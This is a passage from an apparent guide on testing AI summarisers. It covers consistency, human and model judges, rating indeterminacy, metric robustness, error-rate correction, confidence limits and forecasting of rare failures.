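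Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, discuss the question of how many people sit on a criminal jury. The accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15 because the number depends on the jurisdiction, so a model that varies its answer may be right every time. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that questions with several valid answers raise uncertainty scores even for correct outputs. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) argues that variation in answers reflects both ambiguity in the question and gaps in the model's knowledge, and proposes measuring ambiguity from the question's possible interpretations instead.

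Summaries have the advantage that the tester can check each version against the source. This shows that the source supports neither statement about frequency, although it does not settle the question about the paraphrase. The tester can also make the instruction more specific and run it again. If half the summaries omit the side effects, but all include them once the prompt says the reader is a patient, the original instruction was probably ambiguous.

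### Why agreement is not evidence of truth

A reliable system gives the same result each time, but that result can be wrong, as with the broken program that wrote the same sentence about everyone. Bhatnagar and colleagues measure consistency by the average similarity between all pairs of summaries of one document. The broken program would score higher on this measure than a summariser that alternated between Summaries A and B of the inhaler report.

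Real models can also be consistent without being accurate. When Nalbandyan and colleagues repeated questions with different random seeds, Qwen-2 7B, the smallest model they tested, gave the most consistent answers on two of the three exams, but its accuracy on both was low. A stable average can also hide changes in individual answers. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro varied by only 2.3 points between runs, but just 38% of its answers were the same in all five. *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation* found less variation in the answers of a tool for planning conversations about the cost of knee surgery. Three runs had similar average scores, but any two of them differed on 3% to 5% of 408 labels.

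A model can also make the same error every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all have the same meaning as the original wrong answer. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, when all the samples agree, the answer is wrong nearly half the time.

Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY provide the most relevant evidence for summaries. They built financial texts full of similar names and nearby figures, and sampled ten responses to each prompt. In 99% of hallucination cases, their method put all ten responses in one group, so the semantic entropy was zero. With GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy did no better than guessing (0.49). A variant that uses degrees of similarity instead of separate groups scored 0.75 with GPT-5.4 but only 0.47 with the smaller GPT-4.1-mini.

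The 99% may overstate how often the models repeated the same mistake. Pawar and colleagues grouped responses by overall similarity, which can miss a changed figure, so some groups may have contained different wrong figures. Either way, a bank using this method to check only the summaries on which the runs appeared to disagree would have caught about 1% of the cases with hallucinations.

Contested items can also produce agreement. *Why Don't You Know?* found that models often settle on one interpretation of an ambiguous question and answer with apparent confidence. If a summariser always reads "main points" as a health planner would, all ten summaries of the inhaler report will omit the two patients with a rapid heartbeat, and nothing in the runs will show that a patient might have wanted to know about those cases.

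## Grading the outputs with people and with model judges

Ten summaries of a note can agree and still be wrong, so someone has to check them against the note. An expert who takes 5 minutes per summary would need about 33 hours to check the 400 summaries from two runs of 200 notes. Testers therefore give much of the grading to cheaper graders, whose mistakes affect the measured error rate.

### Choosing a grader

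| Grader | Suited to | Typical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, such as a doctor or social worker | Critical facts, severity, and whether a paraphrase is acceptable | Slips from fatigue; personal standards that other experts don't share |
| Lay panel | Whether ordinary readers understand a summary or find it misleading | Missing technical errors; careless answers |
| Coded rule | Numbers, dates, names and internal contradictions | Missing anything the rule's author didn't foresee |
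| Automatic consistency metric, a program that scores how well a source supports a summary | Sorting thousands of summaries for closer reading | Reacting to wording instead of meaning |
| Model judge | Applying written instructions to free text | Leaning towards one reading of the instructions; changing its verdict between runs |

A doctor can judge whether "heart problems" is a fair paraphrase of "a rapid heartbeat" in the inhaler report, but a panel of patients can better judge how ordinary readers would understand the words.

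Model judges are popular because they can grade almost any text cheaply. However, *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that, on a range of text-generation tasks, they are inconsistent when they grade the same text more than once. A tester should therefore have the judge grade some of the summaries twice to see how often its verdict changes.

### What a majority vote hides

Suppose five raters check the statement that two patients dropped out with "heart problems", and three call it unsupported. A majority vote records it as unsupported, just as it would if all five had agreed.

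Adding raters to a majority vote makes their disagreement harder to see. If 60% of all possible raters would call the statement unsupported, a panel of five will reach that verdict about 68% of the time, and a panel of 101 about 98% of the time. The larger panel's label is more repeatable, but 40% of raters would still disagree with it. By contrast, if an item is clear and each rater independently has a 10% chance of mislabeling it, a panel of five will get it wrong less than 1% of the time.

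One agreed label for each item is still useful. A release decision requires a count of errors, and comparing two versions of a summariser requires a fixed standard. Raters can resolve some disagreements by talking, because one of them had missed a sentence in the source or nobody had written a rule. A single label also stops a vendor from excusing errors by calling them contested.

The main reason to keep the disagreement is that readers of the summaries will disagree too. If two patients in five would take "heart problems" to mean a heart attack, a label of "supported" does not help them, and they may be the people the summary harms. Split votes also show the tester which instructions need a clearer rule.

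Testers who store every rating can later report either the majority label or the split among raters, whereas storing only the label loses the split. Reporting a single label is reasonable when someone has the authority to settle the question, but testers should publish the split when different kinds of readers will use the summaries.

### Asking raters for every acceptable answer

Stored votes can still mislead if the form made each rater choose one answer. A rater may think that "supported" and "unsupported" are both reasonable labels for "heart problems" but have to tick one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. They compare forced choice, where the rater picks a single answer, with response-set elicitation, where the rater picks every reasonable answer.

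Suppose ten people rate the "heart problems" statement. Three would accept only "supported", one would accept only "unsupported", and six would accept either. If the six are cautious and tick "unsupported" when they have to choose, the vote is 3 to 7. A panel with three people who accept only "supported" and seven who accept only "unsupported" would produce the same vote. Guerdan and colleagues show that infinitely many patterns of acceptable answers can produce the same forced choices.

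The tester can combine the ten people's ratings in several ways:

| What each rater gives | How the tester combines the ratings | Result for this statement |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | Majority vote | "Unsupported" |
| One answer | Share choosing each answer | 30% "supported", 70% "unsupported" |
| Every acceptable answer | List of the answers with enough support | Both |
| Every acceptable answer | Share accepting each answer | 90% "supported", 70% "unsupported" |

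The shares accepting each answer add up to more than 100% because six raters accept both.

Now suppose the tester has to choose between two model judges. A rigid judge always says "unsupported" and never accepts anything else. A flexible judge accepts "supported" in 80% of runs and "unsupported" in 70%, but says "supported" if it has to choose. Only the rigid judge agrees with the majority label. Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing the shares that accept each answer, by squaring the differences between judge and raters and adding them up:

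- rigid judge: (0.9 − 0)² + (0.7 − 1)² = 0.90
- flexible judge: (0.9 − 0.8)² + (0.7 − 0.7)² = 0.01

A lower figure is better, so the flexible judge is much closer to what the raters think. The tester then averages this figure over all the items. A judge that always accepted both answers would get a good score of 0.10 on this statement, but it would score 1 on any item where all the raters accept only one answer.

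To find out how much the choice of method matters, Guerdan and colleagues tried nine commercial models as judges on eleven real rating tasks, which covered properties such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. An earlier version of the study, with eight models, describes the procedure:

1. They sampled each judge's ratings of every item ten times, asking for one answer and for every acceptable answer.
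2. They ranked the judges by various measures of agreement with human raters and noted which judge came top on each measure.
3. They checked how well the top judge did two practical jobs, which were deciding which outputs to block and estimating what share of outputs had a given property.
4. They compared it with the judge that did the job best.

The human raters in these datasets had to pick one answer, so nobody knew which others they would have accepted. Guerdan and colleagues modelled this with β, the chance that a rater who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. In the example above, six of the seven people who ticked "unsupported" would also have accepted "supported", so β is about 0.86. The researchers repeated the comparison for a range of β values taken from the judges' own answers.

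The judges differed widely in how they chose when they found both answers acceptable. When they rated the fluency of summaries, for example, their values of β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. This affected which judge looked best. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent, but GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first on one forced-choice measure, and using it would have added 28 percentage points to the bias. In another comparison, OpenAI's o3-mini was the best judge but ranked fourth under the standard method. Overall, forced-choice validation picked judges that performed up to 31% worse than those picked with response sets.

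The 31% gap is the largest in the study, and typical gaps are smaller. On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, a standard measure did pick the best judge. The comparison also favours response sets by design, because the researchers scored both practical jobs against the response sets they had modelled. The study shows convincingly that forced choice can lead to selecting the wrong judge, but it doesn't show how often this will happen on a new task.

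Guerdan and colleagues' simplest remedy is to add a clearly defined "maybe" option, which raters must choose whenever both answers are reasonable. If a tester already has a large set of forced choices, raters can answer about 100 of the items both ways, by picking a single answer and by picking every acceptable answer. In the experiments, this was almost as good as having every acceptable answer for every item. Asking for every acceptable answer may take raters more effort. The method also works only when raters choose from a fixed list, so it can't validate a judge that scores summaries from 1 to 100.

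### Consistency metrics that react to wording

Testers can use metamorphic relations on graders as well as on summarisers. For example, rewording a summary without changing its meaning should not change its score for factual consistency. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) applies this test to six widely used metrics that compare a summary directly with its source.

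The study used 711 human-written summaries from three datasets, covering science fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, and computer science papers. GPT-4o rewrote each summary in seven ways: paraphrasing the text, simplifying its sentences, swapping in synonyms, reducing the vocabulary, shortening it, adding an unrelated sentence from the source, and turning statements into equivalent negatives, such as "not cheap" for "expensive".

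Most of the metrics can't read a long document in one go. For each sentence of a summary, a program therefore found the most similar passages in the source, scored the sentence against each of them and kept the highest score. The summary's score was the average over its sentences. These are the main changes in the average scores:

| Metric | Legal summaries | Science fiction and computer science summaries |
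|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.16 fell to 0.07 with synonyms and with negatives | Close to zero throughout |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 fell to 0.21 with paraphrasing | Almost unchanged, except for a rise of 0.04 with an added sentence |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 fell to 0.22 with negatives and rose to 0.48 with an added sentence | Smaller changes in both directions |
| AlignScore | 0.52 fell to 0.38 with paraphrasing and with negatives | In science fiction, 0.18 fell to 0.11 with shortening |
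| UniEval | 0.82 fell to 0.39 with negatives | Fell by more than half with negatives |
| MiniCheck | 0.84 fell to 0.40 with negatives | Fell by about two fifths or more with negatives |

Some of the score drops caused by negatives may have been correct, even though they look like the worst failures. An automatic check found that 54% to 68% of the sentences in the negated summaries contradicted the original, compared with about 5% at most for any other rewrite. Mujahid and colleagues reply that the check is applied to one sentence at a time and can mistake a harmless negative for a contradiction. However, in the example they print, the original says that a type of program learns from observations of fluids and the rewrite says that it does not, so a good metric should score the two versions differently.

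Excluding the negated summaries, UniEval's average score never fell by more than 0.03 and MiniCheck's never fell by more than 0.06. The other metrics' problems with legal summaries are harder to blame on faulty paraphrasing, because the automatic check found almost no contradictions in the paraphrased versions. Averages can also hide changes, because higher scores for some summaries can cancel out lower scores for others.

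BARTScore barely changed on the science fiction summaries, but only because it scored nearly all of them close to zero, even though people had written them. Mujahid and colleagues did not compare the metrics with human judgments of these long summaries, so their results show which metrics are sensitive to wording but not which ones detect errors.

Adding an irrelevant sentence from the source to the science fiction summaries raised all six average scores, probably because a copied sentence is easy to verify. A developer who tuned a summariser to one of these metrics could therefore end up with padded summaries.

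Scores also depended on how much of the source the metric was given. AlignScore's average for the legal summaries was 0.36 when it was given single source sentences and 0.64 when it was also given two neighbouring sentences on each side. With a pass mark of 0.5, a legal summary with the average score would fail at the first setting and pass at the second. Testers should set the pass mark using human-graded summaries of the same kind, scored with the same settings. They can also put errors into good summaries, such as changing "four falls" to "nine falls", and check that the score drops.

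### Panels of model judges

Some researchers have several model judges discuss each output until they reach a consensus, which might be more reliable than using a single judge. *Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 600 Korean essays and 700 machine-written summaries from SummEval, a public collection with human ratings. The judges scored every text from 1 to 5 on several criteria.

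In the debate, one copy of a model played a strict judge and another played a lenient one. Each scored the text, then saw the other's score and reasons and could revise its own score over four rounds. The final score was the average of the two. Song and colleagues measured the typical distance from the human score with the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference. The results for summaries, averaged over six models, were:

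| Arrangement | Typical error | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | – | 4.29 |
| One judge | 0.68 | 3.94 |
| Two neutral judges debating | 0.69 | 3.96 |
| Strict and lenient judges debating | 0.81 | 3.83 |
| One strict judge | 0.88 | 3.67 |
| Strict and lenient judges debating with their scores hidden | 0.99 | 3.67 |

A single judge also did best on the essays, with an error of 0.64 compared with 0.94 for the strict and lenient pair. The roles seem to have caused most of the extra error, since two neutral judges did about as well as one on summaries and only somewhat worse on essays. The strict judge had more influence than the lenient one, and the pair's final score was well below the midpoint of the scores that strict and lenient judges gave alone.

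Using two different models did not solve the problem. The best mixed pair had an error of 0.51 on summaries, higher than the 0.41 of the best single judge in that comparison, the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3.

The study tested only debates between two judges, mostly small models, so a panel of several judges who grade independently might still do better than one judge. Song and colleagues also compared the judges with human scores for each criterion, not with the full range of acceptable ratings. Still, a tester should check that a debate beats a single judge before paying for the extra calls.

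### People and model judges on recent summarisers

The results are more encouraging when judges only have to compare groups of summaries. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compares human-written summaries with those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The five datasets included very long documents, sets of several documents, and texts in 24 languages. Three crowd workers ranked the six summaries of each source without knowing who had written them. They also rated each summary for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness.

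The crowd workers ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66% to 90% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. The five models then acted as judges and picked the human summaries in 70% to 95% of cases. These figures exclude each model's verdicts on its own summaries, because models tend to rate their own writing higher.

When crowd workers rated each quality separately on a 5-point scale, they scored human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than those of GPT and Claude for informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower for coherence. Earlier studies had found that people preferred machine summaries. Liu and colleagues think this is because those studies asked only for an overall preference, which rewards fluent writing. That may be part of the explanation, but their own crowd workers also ranked the summaries overall and favoured the human ones. Rating each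 quality separately may have made the workers look more closely at the content.

The similar results from people and model judges don't show that the judges are right about individual summaries. If people and a model judge each prefer the human summary for 80 of 100 documents, they could still disagree on 40, because the 20 machine summaries the judge prefers may be for different documents than the 20 that people prefer. Liu and colleagues ran a pilot to check that no judge behaved very strangely. They say that their comparison didn't need close agreement between judges and people, but a tester who wants to know which summaries contain errors does need it.

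The ranking can also depend on what evidence graders are allowed to use. When Liu and colleagues checked claims only against the source, human summaries scored below the average of the five models on one dataset, SciNews, where the instructions invited writers to explain technical terms. Their scores rose when the checks also used outside knowledge, because many of the added explanations were true. Allowing outside knowledge suits science writing better than care notes, because only a patient's records can confirm a detail such as how often she uses her inhaler.

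### Correcting a judge's count

When a model judge grades thousands of summaries, the share it flags may be inaccurate because the judge makes mistakes. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2026) points out that using judges without any human-graded examples ignores uncertainty about how good the judges are. A tester who knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake can correct the share with a short calculation.

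Let r be the true share of wrong outputs, f the share the judge flags, s the share of wrong outputs it catches, and c the share of sound outputs it clears. The flagged outputs are the errors it catches plus the sound outputs it flags by mistake:

f = r × s + (1 − r) × (1 − c)

Solving for r gives the corrected error rate:

r = (f + c − 1) ÷ (s + c − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 8% of outputs, catches 80% of true errors and clears 95% of sound outputs. Then

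r = (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 ÷ 0.75 = 4%.

In a test of 1,000 summaries, 40 would be wrong and the judge would flag 32 of them. It would also flag 5% of the 960 correct summaries, or 48, so most of its 80 flags would be false alarms.

If the judge clears 93% of sound summaries instead of 95%, the corrected rate falls from 4% to 0.01 ÷ 0.73, or about 1.4%. If it catches 70% of errors instead of 80%, the corrected rate rises only from 4% to 4.6%. The result is more sensitive to c than to s because most of the summaries are sound, so even a small rate of false alarms produces a large share of the flags.

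To estimate s and c, the tester needs a calibration set of outputs that people and the judge have each graded separately. The set has to include outputs that the judge cleared, because those contain the errors it missed. It also has to be large. If the judge clears 190 of 200 sound outputs, c could plausibly be anywhere from about 91% to 97%, and the corrected error rate anywhere from zero to about 6.5%. At the low end of the range for c, the formula gives a negative error rate, which means that the estimates of c and f are inconsistent.

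The correction also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates in the test as in the calibration set. A judge that catches 80% of errors in ordinary care notes may catch far fewer in damaged or hostile ones. A new version of the summariser may make subtler errors, so the tester should measure s and c again after a major change. If s + c is close to 1, the judge does hardly better than guessing, and the formula is useless.

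On contested items, s and c also depend on how people read the task. Suppose the 1,000 summaries fall into these groups:

| Group | Summaries | Flagged by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on any reasonable reading | 40 | 32 |
| Contested, such as those that say "heart problems" | 60 | 3 |
| Sound on any reasonable reading | 900 | 45 |

On a lenient reading, the contested summaries are sound. The judge then catches 32 of 40 errors (80%) and clears 912 of 960 sound summaries (95%), so the corrected rate is 4%, as before. On a strict reading, the contested summaries are wrong. The judge catches only 35 of 100 errors (35%) and clears 855 of 900 sound summaries (95%), so the corrected rate is

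(0.08 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.35 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 ÷ 0.30 = 10%.

The judge's flags are the same in both calculations, but the human labels that define an error differ. The tester should therefore label the calibration set once for each reading, calculate s and c from each set of labels, and report both error rates. Using the lenient reading's value of s for the strict reading would give an error rate of 4% instead of 10%.

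More elaborate methods have the same difficulty. Prediction-powered inference, for example, uses a small number of human ratings to correct a large number of ratings from a model judge. Guerdan and colleagues warn that the method treats a single human rating of each item as the truth. A majority vote doesn't solve this. If the panel happened to vote that half of the 60 contested summaries were errors, the corrected rate would be 7%, which is wrong on both readings.

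## Calculating a limit on the error rate

Graders can count the errors in the summaries they have read, but a release decision depends on summaries the system has yet to write. Suppose a hospital grades 300 of a system's summaries of patients' notes and finds no errors. The system may still make errors, because a system with a true error rate of 0.5% would produce 300 error-free summaries more than a fifth of the time. If the hospital sampled the notes properly, it can calculate an upper confidence limit, a value that the true error rate exceeds only with a stated small probability.

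### No errors in 300 summaries

Suppose each summary has the same probability p of being wrong, independently of the others. The probability that n summaries are all correct is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence limit is the value of p at which a clean result has a probability of exactly 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 300, p is 0.99%, or about 1%. At any higher error rate, a clean result would be even less likely. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. The 95% means that if many hospitals tested their systems this way, at most 5% of them would calculate a limit below their system's true error rate.

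With more than about 30 cases, the limit is close to 3/n, a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 20 of the hospital's 300 notes were handwritten, the exact limit for those is about 14%, compared with 1% for all 300.

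A limit means little without its confidence level. The same 300 clean summaries give a limit of 0.8% at 90% confidence, 1% at 95% and 1.5% at 99%. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control software in simulations, uses 90% confidence, so it needs only about 45 runs without a failure to claim a failure rate below 5%. At 95% confidence, it would need 59.

Applying the formula is easier than meeting its conditions. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists three requirements for a safety test: enough cases, cases that represent those in real use, and good results that carry over to inputs outside the test. The hospital can make its cases representative by drawing notes at random from those it would send to the summariser, rather than taking the 300 that are easiest to find. The cases must also be independent. If the 300 summaries came from running 30 notes ten times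 each, there may be only 30 independent cases, and the limit could be as high as 9.5%.

Graders must also be able to spot the errors. When a medical study has found no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied, and for how long. If the hospital's graders catch only 80% of errors, the limit on the error rate rises from 1% to about 1.2%.

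Rearranging the formula gives the number of clean cases a tester needs to rule out an error rate of p or more:

n = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − p)

| Error rate to rule out | Clean cases for 95% confidence | Clean cases for 99.99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 917 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9,206 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 92,099 |

The Guardrails AI co-founder's guest article in the AI Verify Foundation's main report puts the bottom right figure at about 10,000, but that many prompts would catch the failure only 63% of the time. Ten thousand is roughly right for a 0.1% failure, so the author may have misplaced a decimal point. It is also the number of prompts in which a 0.01% failure appears once on average, which is easy to confuse with the number needed to make it almost certain to appear. Running 10,000 prompts without a failure is still useful, because it puts a 95% upper limit of 0.03%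 on the error rate. Most testers in the pilot used a few hundred cases, so even a perfect result would have been compatible with an error rate of around 1%.

Clean results also become less informative as failures become rarer. Kaur compares how likely a clean result is under two error rates, one half the other. With 520 prompts, the size of the public AdvBench set of harmful requests, a clean result is about 14 times as likely if the true rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. A clean run of 520 prompts therefore can't support a developer's claim to have halved a 0.1% failure rate.

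### Tests that find some errors

If a test finds errors, the tester can use the Clopper–Pearson method, which extends the reasoning for clean results. The 95% upper limit is the highest error rate at which the test would have at least a 5% chance of finding as few errors as it did. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) applies the method to model judges and gives a short proof that it works. The limit is below the true error rate only if the sample happened to contain unusually few errors, which has a probability of at most 5%.

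Each error adds considerably to the number of summaries needed for a limit of 1%:

| Errors found | Summaries needed for a 95% limit of 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

A tester who grades 300 summaries and finds one error can claim a limit of about 1.6% on the error rate. Grading another 173 without finding an error would not justify lowering the limit to 1%, because the extension gives the system a second chance to pass. *CORE-RL* recommends a similar approach, extending a test only while the early results suggest that it can still reach its target. This saves work but also gives the system a second chance. A system with a true error rate of exactly 1% would pass a fixed test of 299 summaries about 5% of the time, but it would pass 7.6% of the time if the tester allowed one extension to 473 after a single error.

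*Cer-Eval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) warns that if a tester keeps re-evaluating a model in the usual way, the chance of at least one wrong conclusion approaches 100%. Its method uses wider intervals that remain valid even if the tester checks the results after every item. A simpler solution is to decide the number of summaries in advance and report whatever the result is at that number.

An interval with both a lower and an upper end usually allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. With no errors in 300, the interval runs from 0 to 1.2%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the lower end often stays at zero when failures are rare, because raising it takes an extremely large sample.

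### Adding contested summaries

The calculations so far require a yes-or-no verdict on each summary, which contested summaries don't have. Suppose a tester grades 600 summaries, each of a different note, and asks the graders for every verdict they consider reasonable:

| Verdict | Summaries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on every reasonable reading | 18 | 3% |
| Contested | 42 | 7% |
| Acceptable on every reasonable reading | 540 | 90% |

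The observed error rate is 3% (exact 95% interval 1.8% to 4.7%) if the contested summaries count as acceptable and 10% (7.7% to 12.7%) if they count as wrong. A tester who can't say which way of counting is right should report the range from 1.8% to 12.7%.

Grading more summaries shrinks only part of this range. If the shares stayed the same, the results would be:

| Summaries graded | Observed range | Range with sampling error | Expert time at 5 minutes each |
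|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3% to 10% | 1.8% to 12.7% | 50 hours |
| 6,000 | 3% to 10% | 2.6% to 10.8% | 500 hours |
| 60,000 | 3% to 10% | 2.9% to 10.2% | 5,000 hours |

The seven-point gap remains because it comes from disagreement about the task, so a clearer definition of the task can narrow it. Suppose a doctor writes a rule on paraphrases that settles 30 of the 42 contested summaries, making 20 acceptable and 10 wrong. The observed range is then 4.7% to 6.7%, or 3.1% to 9.0% with sampling error, without anyone grading a new document. The doctor should write the rule without seeing how it affects the totals.

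The idea of reporting a range comes from Guerdan and colleagues, who offer two ways to calculate one for forced-choice tasks. The prevalence bound requires only an estimate of how many items are contested. The partition bound also requires the tester to identify those items, and it was much narrower in their simulation. They wanted to estimate how often a system gives an answer that is valid on at least one reading, which corresponds to the lenient count. Readers who hold the strict view also need the other end of the range, so the example here extends the idea to both ends.

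Suppose the tester had only a majority vote, which marked 39 of the 600 summaries as wrong, and a rough estimate that 42 were contested. If all 39 were contested, the lenient error rate would be zero. If none were, all 42 contested summaries would be among those that passed, and the strict rate would be (39 + 42) ÷ 600, or 13.5%. Knowing which 42 summaries are contested narrows the range from 0–13.5% to 3–10%.

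The estimate of 42 is also uncertain. If the tester had examined a random sample of 100 summaries and found 7 contested, the exact 95% interval for the contested share would be about 3% to 14%.

Guerdan and colleagues mention the shortcut of treating items as contested when agreement between raters falls below some threshold. Careless errors can then look like real disagreement. If five raters each have an independent 10% chance of mislabelling a clear item, they will split three to two on about 8% of clear items. Among the 558 clear summaries in the example, that is about 45 false alarms, more than the 42 summaries that really are contested. Asking raters to look again at the split items and name every verdict they would accept removes many of these false alarms.

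The choice of how to count contested answers also affects tests that find no clear errors. Kaur points out that a failure rate depends on the scoring rule, so a stricter judge that flags borderline answers raises the rate even if the model hasn't changed. If 21 of 300 summaries are contested and none is clearly wrong, the upper limit on the error rate is 1% when contested summaries count as correct, but the observed rate is 7% when they count as errors, before any allowance for sampling error. A vendor who reports only "no errors in 300" leaves out the 7%, which is the more important figure.

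### Combining ordinary and stressed inputs

Suppose a tester grades 300 summaries of ordinary notes and finds 6 errors (2%), then grades 300 summaries of very long or damaged files and finds 60 (20%). Pooling them gives an error rate of 11%, but only because the tester chose equal numbers of each. To estimate the error rate in use, the tester has to weight each group by how often it occurs:

total rate = (ordinary share × ordinary rate) + (stressed share × stressed rate)

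If stressed inputs make up 1% of use, the total is 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 20%, or about 2.2%. If they make up 10%, it is 3.8%. The hospital can estimate the share of stressed inputs by counting long or damaged files in a random sample of the documents it receives. If people agree only that the share lies between 1% and 10%, the tester should report a range of 2.2% to 3.8%.

These figures also need an allowance for sampling error. A simple and slightly cautious method is to take the upper end of the exact 95% interval for each group, which is 4.3% for the ordinary notes and 25% for the stressed ones, and combine them with the same weights:

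| Stressed share of use | Estimated total error rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.2% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 3.8% | 6.4% |

Contested summaries widen the range again. If counting them as wrong raised the observed rates to 6% on ordinary notes and 45% on stressed ones, the total could be from 2.2% to 9.9%, before sampling error. The low figure uses the lenient reading and a 1% stressed share, and the high figure uses the strict reading and a 10% share. Showing both calculations lets readers see how much of the range comes from disagreement and how much from not knowing the share.

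Most of the sampling error in the total comes from the ordinary notes, because they make up most of the use. For the most precise total, the number graded in each group should be proportional to

share of use × √[error rate × (1 − error rate)].

At the rates above, this means spending about 24% of the grading effort on stressed inputs if they make up 10% of use, and 3% if they make up 1%. Wang and colleagues automate a similar idea by splitting a test set into groups with similar results and taking the next item from the group that contributes most to the uncertainty. When they tested GPT-4o on three public benchmarks, this cut the number of items needed by 20% to 40%. A tester who wants to learn how a summariser fails on damaged files would still grade more of them than the formula gives.

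The stressed rate in the formula has to come from a random sample of stressed inputs, not from an adversarial search. The share of hostile inputs can also change quickly once attackers find a trick that works. It is safer to report adversarial results separately, perhaps with a few scenarios for how common attacks might become.

When a system passes an adversarial test with no failures, the calculation is different because the prompts are not a random sample of real use. Kaur suggests calculating how much more likely a safe system is to pass than an unsafe one. Suppose a red team breaks 90% of unsafe systems but also 10% of safe ones. A safe system is then nine times as likely to pass (90%) as an unsafe one (10%). Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 ordinary benchmark prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that a system's failure rate is 0.05% rather than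 0.1%.

If a red team breaks 90% of safe systems and 90% of unsafe ones, its failure to break a system provides no evidence about whether that system is safe. Kaur's percentages are illustrative. To use the method, a tester would need the red team's record against systems already known to be safe or unsafe, and few teams are likely to have one.

### Forecasting failures from the riskiest inputs

Some failures are too rare to show up in any test of practical size. Wu and Hilton (2024) note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that when a failure is much rarer than 1 in n, a random sample of n almost always contains none. The sample looks the same whether the true rate is 1 in 10 billion or far lower. Researchers have developed two ways of estimating such rates from smaller tests.

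*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) extrapolates from the inputs most likely to cause the failure. It defines an input's elicitation probability as the probability that the model's response shows a given behaviour. For a summariser, this could be the probability that a summary of a particular note includes a diagnosis that isn't in the note. One run shows only whether the failure occurred, but many runs on each note can show that one note causes it 1% of the time and another 0.1%.

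The method has four steps:

1. Draw some inputs at random, such as 1,000 notes, from the same source as those in real use.
2. Estimate each input's elicitation probability p.
3. Take the ten highest values and fit a trend to how they rise as the inputs become rarer.
4. Extend the trend to the number of inputs expected in use.

The trend is a straight line if the tester plots −ln(−ln p) against the logarithm of the number of inputs. In practice, this means that each tenfold increase in the number of inputs multiplies −ln p for the riskiest one by about the same factor. In this invented example, the factor is two thirds:

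| Number of notes | −ln p for the riskiest note | Elicitation probability p | How the tester knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% | Forecast |

A hospital that plans to summarise 100,000 notes would forecast that at least one note will produce an invented diagnosis about 13% of the times it is summarised, although no note in the test exceeded about 1%. The hospital could also use the forecasts to estimate the chance of at least one invented diagnosis across all the notes. Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even when no single input is very risky, because small probabilities add up.

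The main tests of the method used requests to Claude models for dangerous chemical and biological information. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 queries, based on a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the settings tested for this measure, 72% of forecasts were that close. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. A factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision, since it would make the hospital's 13% compatible with a true value of 1.3%.

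Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for up to three orders of magnitude more queries than they had measured, such as from 100 to 100,000. They expect the method to work at larger scales but had no data to check this. The forecast assumes that the trend continues beyond the test. Because the trend is fitted to only ten values, the forecast is also sensitive to which inputs are in the sample. The test inputs must also come from the same distribution as those in use. If the hospital starts sending discharge letters to a system it tested on nurses' notes, the forecast no longer applies.

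Published margins can easily leave out uncertainty about the trend itself. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) also extrapolates to rare failures, and plots margins that widen the further it extrapolates. But these margins assume that the trend does not curve, so the true uncertainty may be larger. In one case, a direct count found 8 failures in 100,000 outputs. Even one direct count of that size lets a tester check whether an extrapolation is roughly right.

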